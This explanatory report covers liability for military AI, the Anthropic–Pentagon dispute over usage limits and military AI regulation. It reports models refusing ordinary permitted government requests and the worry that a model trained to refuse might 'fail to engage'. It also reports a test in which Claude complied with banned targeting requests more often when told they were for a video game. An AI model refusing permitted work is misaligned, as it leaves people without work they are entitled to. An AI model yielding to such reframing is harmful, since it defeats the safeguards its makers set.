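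Families of soldiers who die on duty now receive $100,000, plus up to $500,000 if the soldier kept the standard life insurance. The amount does not depend on how good any software involved was or whether it had been tested, so the payments support families but give no one a reason to test more.

The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Richards v. United States* defended the rule by citing precedent, uniform benefits and the military's mission. Justice Clarence Thomas has long objected to the rule, as the Los Angeles Times notes in *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026). Congress has made one narrow exception, which lets service members file claims with the Pentagon over malpractice in military hospitals. *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault* (Kime, 2026) reports on a proposal modelled on that exception.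 Neither the exception nor the proposal covers defective weapons.

### The supplier's defence and a model that learned

Because the government is immune, injured people often sue its suppliers. They then face the government contractor defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his family blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Court ruled that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

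1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence follows from the discretionary function exception. If families cannot sue the government for choosing a hatch, they should not be able to challenge the same choice by suing the company that built the hatch.

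This is harder to apply to the drone software. An officer could look at an engineer's drawing of the hatch, but there was no such drawing of the model's response to the convoy, because the model learned it from examples.

Suppose the contract required the software to identify vehicles correctly 95% of the time in listed conditions. That target does not cover what the software should do with unfamiliar vehicles. In *Boyle*, the justices gave the example of an air conditioner: if the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer still has to include any safety feature that state law requires, because the government made no decision about it. An accuracy target looks much like a cooling capacity. The company would have a stronger defence if Army officers had also approved the training data and the level of confidence at which the software flags a target. The government can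 also approve a flaw later. In litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, an appeals court accepted in 2008 that reordering a product with knowledge of its defects can count as approval.

A loose specification makes the second condition easy to meet. Software that has to be right 95% of the time can be wrong 50 times in 1,000 and still conform, so a single fatal error does little to show that it didn't. But a looser specification is also harder to call precise. Mislabelled training images would cause the company more trouble, because a judge might compare them to a badly made part, which *Boyle* does not normally cover. Updates are also a problem, because the Army's approval of version four does not necessarily extend to version five, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models leaves little time to check each one.

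The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A company that saw its software fail in a trial on similar convoys has to tell the Army, but one that never ran the trial has nothing to disclose. The condition therefore discourages companies from hiding bad results but does little to encourage them to look for any. Suppliers can reply that testing still helps them, because when an officer accepts a known weakness, the government becomes responsible for that decision.

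The *Boyle* defense generally does not protect makers of stock products. A company that sells the Pentagon the same language model it sells to law firms would therefore probably get less protection than the maker of a custom targeting system. If the Pentagon had the company retrain the model for a particular task, the company could more easily defend the changes the Pentagon specified.

### From Saleh to Hencely

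Lower courts later built a broader defence for contractors in war zones. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said contractors had abused them at the Abu Ghraib prison sued companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators there. A divided appeals court in Washington held that federal law displaces claims against a contractor "integrated into combatant activities" under military command, even if the contractor broke the rules. The company in the convoy case could have asked a judge to dismiss the suit solely on the ground that its software was part of combat.

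The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely was a 20-year-old soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan when he confronted a suicide bomber in 2016. The bomber killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. He worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base. The Army had approved him under a policy of hiring Afghans, even though it knew he had once been involved with the Taliban. But its investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which had let him take tools he did not need and walk around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour.

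Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct being challenged. Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions, so Hencely could sue under South Carolina law. Fluor and the Trump administration argued that the federal government's war powers alone block such suits. In response, Thomas cited an 1804 case in which the Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship under unlawful orders. The Court let Hencely's suit continue without deciding whether Fluor owed him anything.

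The soldiers' families in the convoy case would have a similar claim if the company had skipped a test its contract required. Their claim would be much weaker if an Army officer had lowered the confidence threshold to find more targets, because they would then be challenging a military decision. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, a lawyer says contractors will now have to show a close link between the disputed conduct and a specific federal policy.

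The company and the Army would often share the blame. The company would argue that the officer who approved the strike caused the deaths. The families would reply that he had only seconds to decide and only the software's label to rely on. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* describes this kind of trial, in which the contractor blames the military, demands sensitive documents and cross-examines commanders about wartime decisions. The lower court had found that it could resolve Hencely's claims without judging military decisions, which would be harder in a case about a missile strike.

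The ruling in *Hencely* also casts some doubt on the part of *Koohi* that protected the makers of Aegis, because the *Koohi* court did not ask whether the government had chosen the alleged defects. But *Koohi* also denied any duty of care to people whom the armed forces fire on, and Hencely was not one of them. In 1993 a federal judge in California applied *Koohi* to the families of Marines killed by an American Maverick missile in the Gulf War, and dismissed their suit against its maker, Hughes Aircraft. The families in the convoy case would have to persuade a judge that the 1993 decision is no longer reliable after *Hencely*.

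They would also need a favourable state law. Franklin Rosenblatt, a former Army lawyer, told Task & Purpose that the ruling could lead to many suits if some states make such claims easy to bring (*Military contractors no longer have 'immunity' to lawsuits brought by troops*). Congress could restore the broader protection by statute, as it once did for contractors that tested atomic weapons.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

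Foreign victims have had less success with damages claims. In 2008 former Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI, an American company that had supplied interrogators there. Only two of their 20 original claims survived to the final trial, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026.

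Both claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over violations of international law. On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that judges may not create new claims under it, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) describes. The ruling left at most three eighteenth-century offences to sue over: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The detainees argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and on 28 August ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal lets the detainees sue on another basis, but more than 20 years after the events they would probably be too late.

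Losing the statute makes little difference to the civilians in the convoy case, because a careless misidentification was never close to torture. They would have to sue under ordinary injury law, either of an American state or of the country where the strike happened. Nothing in the majority's reasoning in *Hencely* limits it to American soldiers. But the company could argue that the case belongs in a foreign court, and *Koohi* would be a more direct obstacle for the civilians than it was for Hencely.

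### Secrets and indemnities

A claim that survives these defences can still fail for lack of evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep out of a trial any information whose disclosure would endanger national security, even when the government is not a party. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Families sued General Dynamics, which made the ship's Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun that had not stopped the attack. Appeals courts upheld the dismissal of these suits because a trial would have revealed military secrets. The families in the convoy case would need the training images, test results and confidence settings, which the Army would probably keep secret.

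If families won, the company might not bear the cost. Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the Pentagon can promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" risks that the contract defines. Such an indemnity does not block a claim, and it may help families by ensuring there is money to pay them, but taxpayers bear the cost. The standard clause covers ordinary negligence, but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers. Suppliers have a strong reason to ask for an indemnity, because in 1977 the Supreme Court extended *Feres* to cases where a serviceman sues a contractor, so the contractor cannot recover the money from the government under the Tort Claims Act. CACI had also tried to make the United States pay for the Abu Ghraib verdict, but that claim ended once the verdict no longer stood.

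The SAFETY Act of 2002 also protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism products, by ruling out punitive damages and limiting liability to an amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security sets. For products that the department also certifies, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies. The Act covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism that harms people or property in the United States, or certain American aircraft and ships. It could protect the maker of an AI system that shoots down drones over a stadium, but not the company in the convoy case.

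### Europe's product rules and combat immunity

EU product liability law covers more military AI than the AI Act does, at least on paper. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 has no general defence exemption. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for death or injury caused by a defect even if they were not careless. If the convoy's soldiers had served in the Polish army and a European company had made the software, their families could try to claim under the directive. A judge could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove one. That presumption would help the families if the model's errors were hard to explain.

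The families would still have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and it is unclear how much safety anyone can expect from a weapon in battle. In most countries the company could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The government might refuse to release secret evidence. A judge hearing the civilians' claim would first have to decide whether an EU country's law applied.

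In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI and prove that a fault caused their injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably changed little for military AI, since the rule on evidence relied on the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems, which doesn't cover systems that are solely military.

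The directive gives nobody a claim against an army for how it uses a product. Such claims depend on national law, which varies. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected damages claims over the strike in 2016. It ruled that the country's law on official liability does not apply to combat missions abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duty in any case. In 2020 the Constitutional Court questioned the first reason but let the decision stand on the second.

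British soldiers can sue in some cases where *Feres* would stop Americans. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a British tank fired on another by mistake, killing two of its crew. The claimants said the Ministry of Defence should have trained crews better and given them equipment to help them recognise friendly vehicles. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects decisions in battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let the claims go to trial because the immunity does not necessarily cover decisions about equipment and training that officials make far from the fighting. Buying badly tested targeting software could be such a decision.

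### Does immunity protect judgement or excuse carelessness?

Supporters of immunity worry that commanders will hesitate if they expect a lawyer to question every decision, and that juries in different states will set conflicting standards for one army. The Trump administration argued in *Hencely* that military contractors should not face state injury suits, as Fritze (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*. Suppliers may refuse dangerous work or charge more for it. If the company in the convoy case expected a 5% chance of a $100 million judgment, it might add $5 million to its price, which the government would pay.

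That addition to the price would also help buyers compare risks. A rival whose software had only a 1% chance of the same accident would need to add $1 million, so the safer product would look cheaper.

Critics think this legal protection weakens the incentive to test. Suppose extra trials cost $2 million and cut the chance of the accident from 5% to 1%. A company that would have to pay the full $100 million saves $4 million on average, so the trials are worth running. If legal defences defeat nine claims in ten, it saves only $400,000 and has no financial reason to run them. With a full indemnity, it saves nothing. The VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed *Hencely* as a victory for service members harmed by negligent contractors.

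The best answer to the critics is that the Army can refuse to buy software that has not been properly tested, and it has reason to do so because it wants to protect its own soldiers. This is much less reassuring when the people at risk are civilians or when the Army is in a hurry.

More liability does not always mean more safety. In 1994 Congress freed the makers of small aircraft from most claims over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less likely, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. Soldiers might also rely less on software if they knew that nobody would pay damages for its mistakes. But an officer with seconds to approve a strike cannot make up for a gap in the training data that the company could have found months earlier. The case for liability is therefore strongest for flaws that only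 the supplier could have found in time.

### Claims that can still succeed

| Who sues | Whom | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' families | The supplier | It broke its instructions, hid a known danger or sold a product with a flaw that the government had not chosen |
| Foreign civilians' families | The supplier | The same, and that it owed a duty of care to people in or near a target |
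| Civilians hurt at an American test range | The US government | Officials carelessly broke a specific, mandatory rule |
| A contractor's injured employees overseas | Their employer or its insurer | The injury arose from their work |
| The US government | The supplier | It broke the contract or knowingly made a false claim for payment |

The government has the strongest position of these claimants, because none of the immunities protects a supplier from its own customer. It can reject software that fails the contract's tests or require the company to fix it. After accepting a made-to-order product, it can normally still claim for hidden defects and fraud. Standard terms for commercial products have been more favorable to suppliers and have usually excluded the wider losses a defect causes, so the Pentagon might recover the price of a faulty model but not the cost of a destroyed convoy.

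The False Claims Act is a stronger threat. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the company certified trials that it never ran, and the software was worthless, a $50 million contract could cost it $150 million. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Not knowing about a danger helps a supplier under *Boyle*'s third condition, but a company that avoids finding out whether its certificate is true can still be liable under the Act, because "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

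But the families would get none of this money, and the Act is of little use if officials paid the company knowing that it had skipped the trials. Secrecy can also end such a suit. In the 1990s Nira Schwartz, an engineer, accused the defence company TRW of falsifying tests of software meant to tell enemy warheads from decoys. The government declined to join her suit and later invoked the state secrets privilege, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

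## Whether suppliers can set limits by contract

A company that sells AI to the armed forces could fill some of these gaps by forbidding certain uses in its contract. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, tried this with the Pentagon. By November 2026 it had won one court case over the Pentagon's response and lost another, and the Pentagon had largely turned to other suppliers. The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms can delay a military use of AI but rarely prevent it while competitors sell a similar product with fewer conditions.

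### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

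In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 then required in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, which had originally filled 25 pages according to Hindustan Times, but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop them. If he refused, the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from specified government work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

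Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

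### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
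| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Is a bad motive necessary?** | Yes | No |
| **Was it retaliation for speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open dispute over contract terms. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped that claim after the company submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that it did not trust the company and feared it might sabotage a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides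 when to install it.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The same limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain, and the Pentagon raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and in it he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

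Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read section 4713 more broadly. They decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

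The different wording explains why one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the judges disagreed about free speech. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, while Lin concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to these measures. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth told military suppliers to cut all ties with the company, an order the government later conceded he had no statutory authority to give. But Lin reviewed that wider ban too, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work.

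The judges also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's version were only contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Claude had refused some government requests, but in the example Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

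### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She thought Congress meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

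Critics worry about how far that reading could go. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills, or a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, is now a supply-chain risk. The cloud example is more worrying because the statute concerns information technology and the logistics company would not be changing any product.

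On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, and had ignored evidence of retaliation. It also argued that Hegseth had not given the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires, and that the ruling conflicted with the court's precedents on fair procedure, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

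Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, contractors must be ready to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but they can use it for unrelated business. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

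### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that suppliers lack democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's executives. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses, defence policy would depend partly on which company had won which contract. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but not that a company may become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

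The other argument is that soldiers need to know their equipment will work. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The crew of a ship under drone attack could not wait for an answer. Uncertainty about what the terms allow can also cause hesitation. An Anthropic executive once questioned another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the D.C. Circuit majority still treated the episode as a reason for concern. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lawfare argued that the designation had serious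 legal problems but agreed that there were some concerns about Claude's reliability as a supply.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons for a designation. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The Pentagon replies that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products it buys from other contractors. That is a real difficulty, although Michael's original memorandum did not mention it and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it.

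### Anthropic's case

Anthropic put its limits in the contract, where the Pentagon could plan around them or reject them, whereas a saboteur hides what he has done to a product. Suppliers of other equipment also state what it cannot safely do. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can publish a maximum speed without taking command decisions away from the air force.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard against such surveillance if the law does not yet cover it.

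Anthropic's reasons are moral as well as technical. Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and the company told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its values. A limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes good enough, but one based on values might never end. The Pentagon also has more reason to defer to Anthropic on reliability, since the company knows how its models fail, than on values, where it has no special authority.

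A test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, published in November, supports the worry about reliability. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that researchers showed leading models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses. When shown real satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Iran, it marked the school as a target 69% of the time, while OpenAI's three models never did.

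The same results cast doubt on whether Anthropic's models refuse requests that its rules ban. Since October its general terms have banned using Claude to build targeting software, yet no automatic filter blocked any of the requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 complied 36% of the time when asked plainly and 82% when told it was for a video game. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. The researchers tested commercial models rather than the Pentagon's version, and marking a picture is very different from firing a weapon. Still, the results make it harder to believe that training alone would have stopped the military from using Claude to find targets.

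### A limit on paper or in the model

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Anthropic would have had trouble checking whether the military obeyed them. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude records for them. To sue for a breach, the company would first have to learn of one, perhaps from a leak or a whistleblower.

Training a model to refuse forbidden tasks would be a stronger safeguard, because it does not depend on the customer's honesty. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, that training can justify a designation. A supplier must therefore choose between a written limit that it cannot monitor and a built-in limit that may lose it the Pentagon's business. It could avoid the choice if the Pentagon agreed to outside inspections, which seems unlikely on classified networks.

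### What the competitors accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts of similar size in the summer of 2025. Records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government show an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. In a statement of principles on 8 July 2026, it said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI also said in the statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make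 them alone".

The first two of these limits sound almost identical to those the Pentagon refused from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI's clauses mostly repeat what law and Pentagon policy already require, which would make them compatible with "all lawful uses". Amodei suggested something like this in a leaked internal memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. Another explanation is Lin's finding that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public campaign for them. OpenAI's short summary fits either explanation.

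In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had "never raised" its concerns, but he did not name them, so this is only weak evidence of what Google or xAI had agreed to.

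### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude at once. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. On 20 November Michael said the military was not using Claude for "war activities", although the National Security Agency had still been testing Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Mythos, in August.

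Anthropic's refusal therefore inconvenienced the Pentagon for roughly seven months but did not rule out either forbidden use, because the law stayed the same and other companies were willing to supply models. A refusal prevents a use only if every capable supplier also refuses. If four suppliers each had an independent 70% chance of holding out, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%. In practice the decisions are not independent, since each company that gives in makes holding out look more futile to the rest. Suppliers could try to agree on common limits, but competitors that jointly refuse a customer may break antitrust law.

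Refusing also costs some suppliers more than others. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, mainly because military contractors would drop its products. Yet on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A company that sells mostly to the armed forces could hardly afford to refuse.

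A supplier has more power when nobody else can match its product. Mythos is the best example, since the government kept working with Anthropic on it while defending the designation in court. But such leads don't last long, and a government that depends on one supplier has a strong reason to pay for a second. A contract with an American company also places no limit on China's armed forces, so a Pentagon planner who fears falling behind will see it as restraining only the United States.

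## Whether defence uses should stay outside civilian AI law

If a supplier's refusal can only delay a military use of AI, lasting limits have to come from governments. Many governments want to keep military AI out of civilian law, arguing that armed forces already have their own rules. Rights groups want a narrower exemption that no longer covers domestic security systems and dual-use products. Some American senators and policy groups want a separate, binding law for military AI.

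The choice between these positions depends mostly on whether the armed forces' own rules work. The best public evidence comes from the United States, where the rules are fairly detailed but the Pentagon has cut many of the people who apply them.

### Three positions

The EU's member governments pushed for the broad exemption in the AI Act, and Recital 24 gives their legal reasons. There are also practical reasons for the exemption. Regulators applying civilian safety law assess whether a product could injure someone, but a missile must be able to do so to be useful. A ship's captain may sensibly accept a missile-defence system that sometimes fires at a bird, because without it a missile could sink the ship. An inspector's records of how that system fails would also be very useful to an enemy.

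These reasons are much weaker for a face-recognition camera at a railway station. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other rights groups worry most about such domestic systems. Lawmakers could narrow the exemption by borrowing the "required" test from Britain's data protection law, so that an organisation would have to justify the exemption for each duty and each system. Suppliers would face more disputes about borderline products, and regulators would need staff with security clearances. Targeting software would probably stay exempt, so the narrower exemption would do little for the people most at risk in a war.

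A separate law would cover military AI systems. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus urges Congress to write such rules into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit senators with starting this work but think important gaps remain in protecting civilians. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the "highest-risk" military uses, though Broadband Breakfast asks which uses it means.

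Congress could narrow the exemption for domestic systems and also pass a military law. Passing a military law would be harder for the EU, because its member states have kept most power over their armed forces.

### What the armed forces' own rules require

| Rule | What it requires | Who applies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | A state must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances | The state's own lawyers | No outside body checks the review, and the state need not publish it |
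| State responsibility | A state must make good the harm its forces cause by breaking the law of armed conflict | Other states, and sometimes an international court | The court needs the state's consent |
| Command responsibility | Commanders must prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about | Military, national or international courts | It applies only if someone commits a crime |
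| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | The Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and controllable, and its users should reduce unwanted bias | Each member state | They carry no legal penalty |

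The law of armed conflict binds states and people rather than software. Attackers must aim only at fighters and military objects. They must take feasible precautions, such as checking what a target is, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Whether an AI system lets officers tell military targets from civilian ones depends heavily on where they use it. Suppose a program recognises 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a front line where 900 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 855 military vehicles and five civilian ones. On a road where only 50 of 1,000 are military, it flags about 48 of each, so half of those flagged are civilian. An Article 36 review that approved the program based on the front-line figures would be a poor guide to its reliability on the road. A careful review would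 limit where officers may use the program, and someone would then have to enforce those limits.

Software also changes more often than a rifle does. An update can alter its error rates, so a state has to decide how large a change requires a new review. It also has to decide whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or "means of warfare". If the state treats the program as ordinary office software, its lawyers may never review it. The United States has not joined the protocol, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. China has joined but publishes almost nothing about its reviews.

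Command responsibility does not fill the gap, because software cannot commit a crime and an officer who honestly relies on a wrong label usually hasn't committed one either. A commander who kept using a system after repeated reports that it was selecting civilians as targets would be much easier to prosecute. State responsibility does not depend on anyone's personal guilt, but enforcing it is slow. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for an invasion and occupation that began in 1998, in a case Congo had brought in 1999.

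NATO's principles give member states a common vocabulary, and NATO set up a board in 2022 to turn them into practical standards. An ally that ignores the principles risks little more than criticism from other allies.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2026

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can consist of deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own target, so a person does not have to approve each strike.

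Most weapons of that kind need two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and that realistic tests are planned. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

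The directive appears not to have changed in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July 2026) still describes the 2023 process as the one in force, and no revision had become public by early December. The directive's central phrase still has no clear definition, and critics also disagree about what it covers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

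The doctrine on how American forces choose targets did change. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In current practice, according to the document, a human starts each action. A new chapter describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

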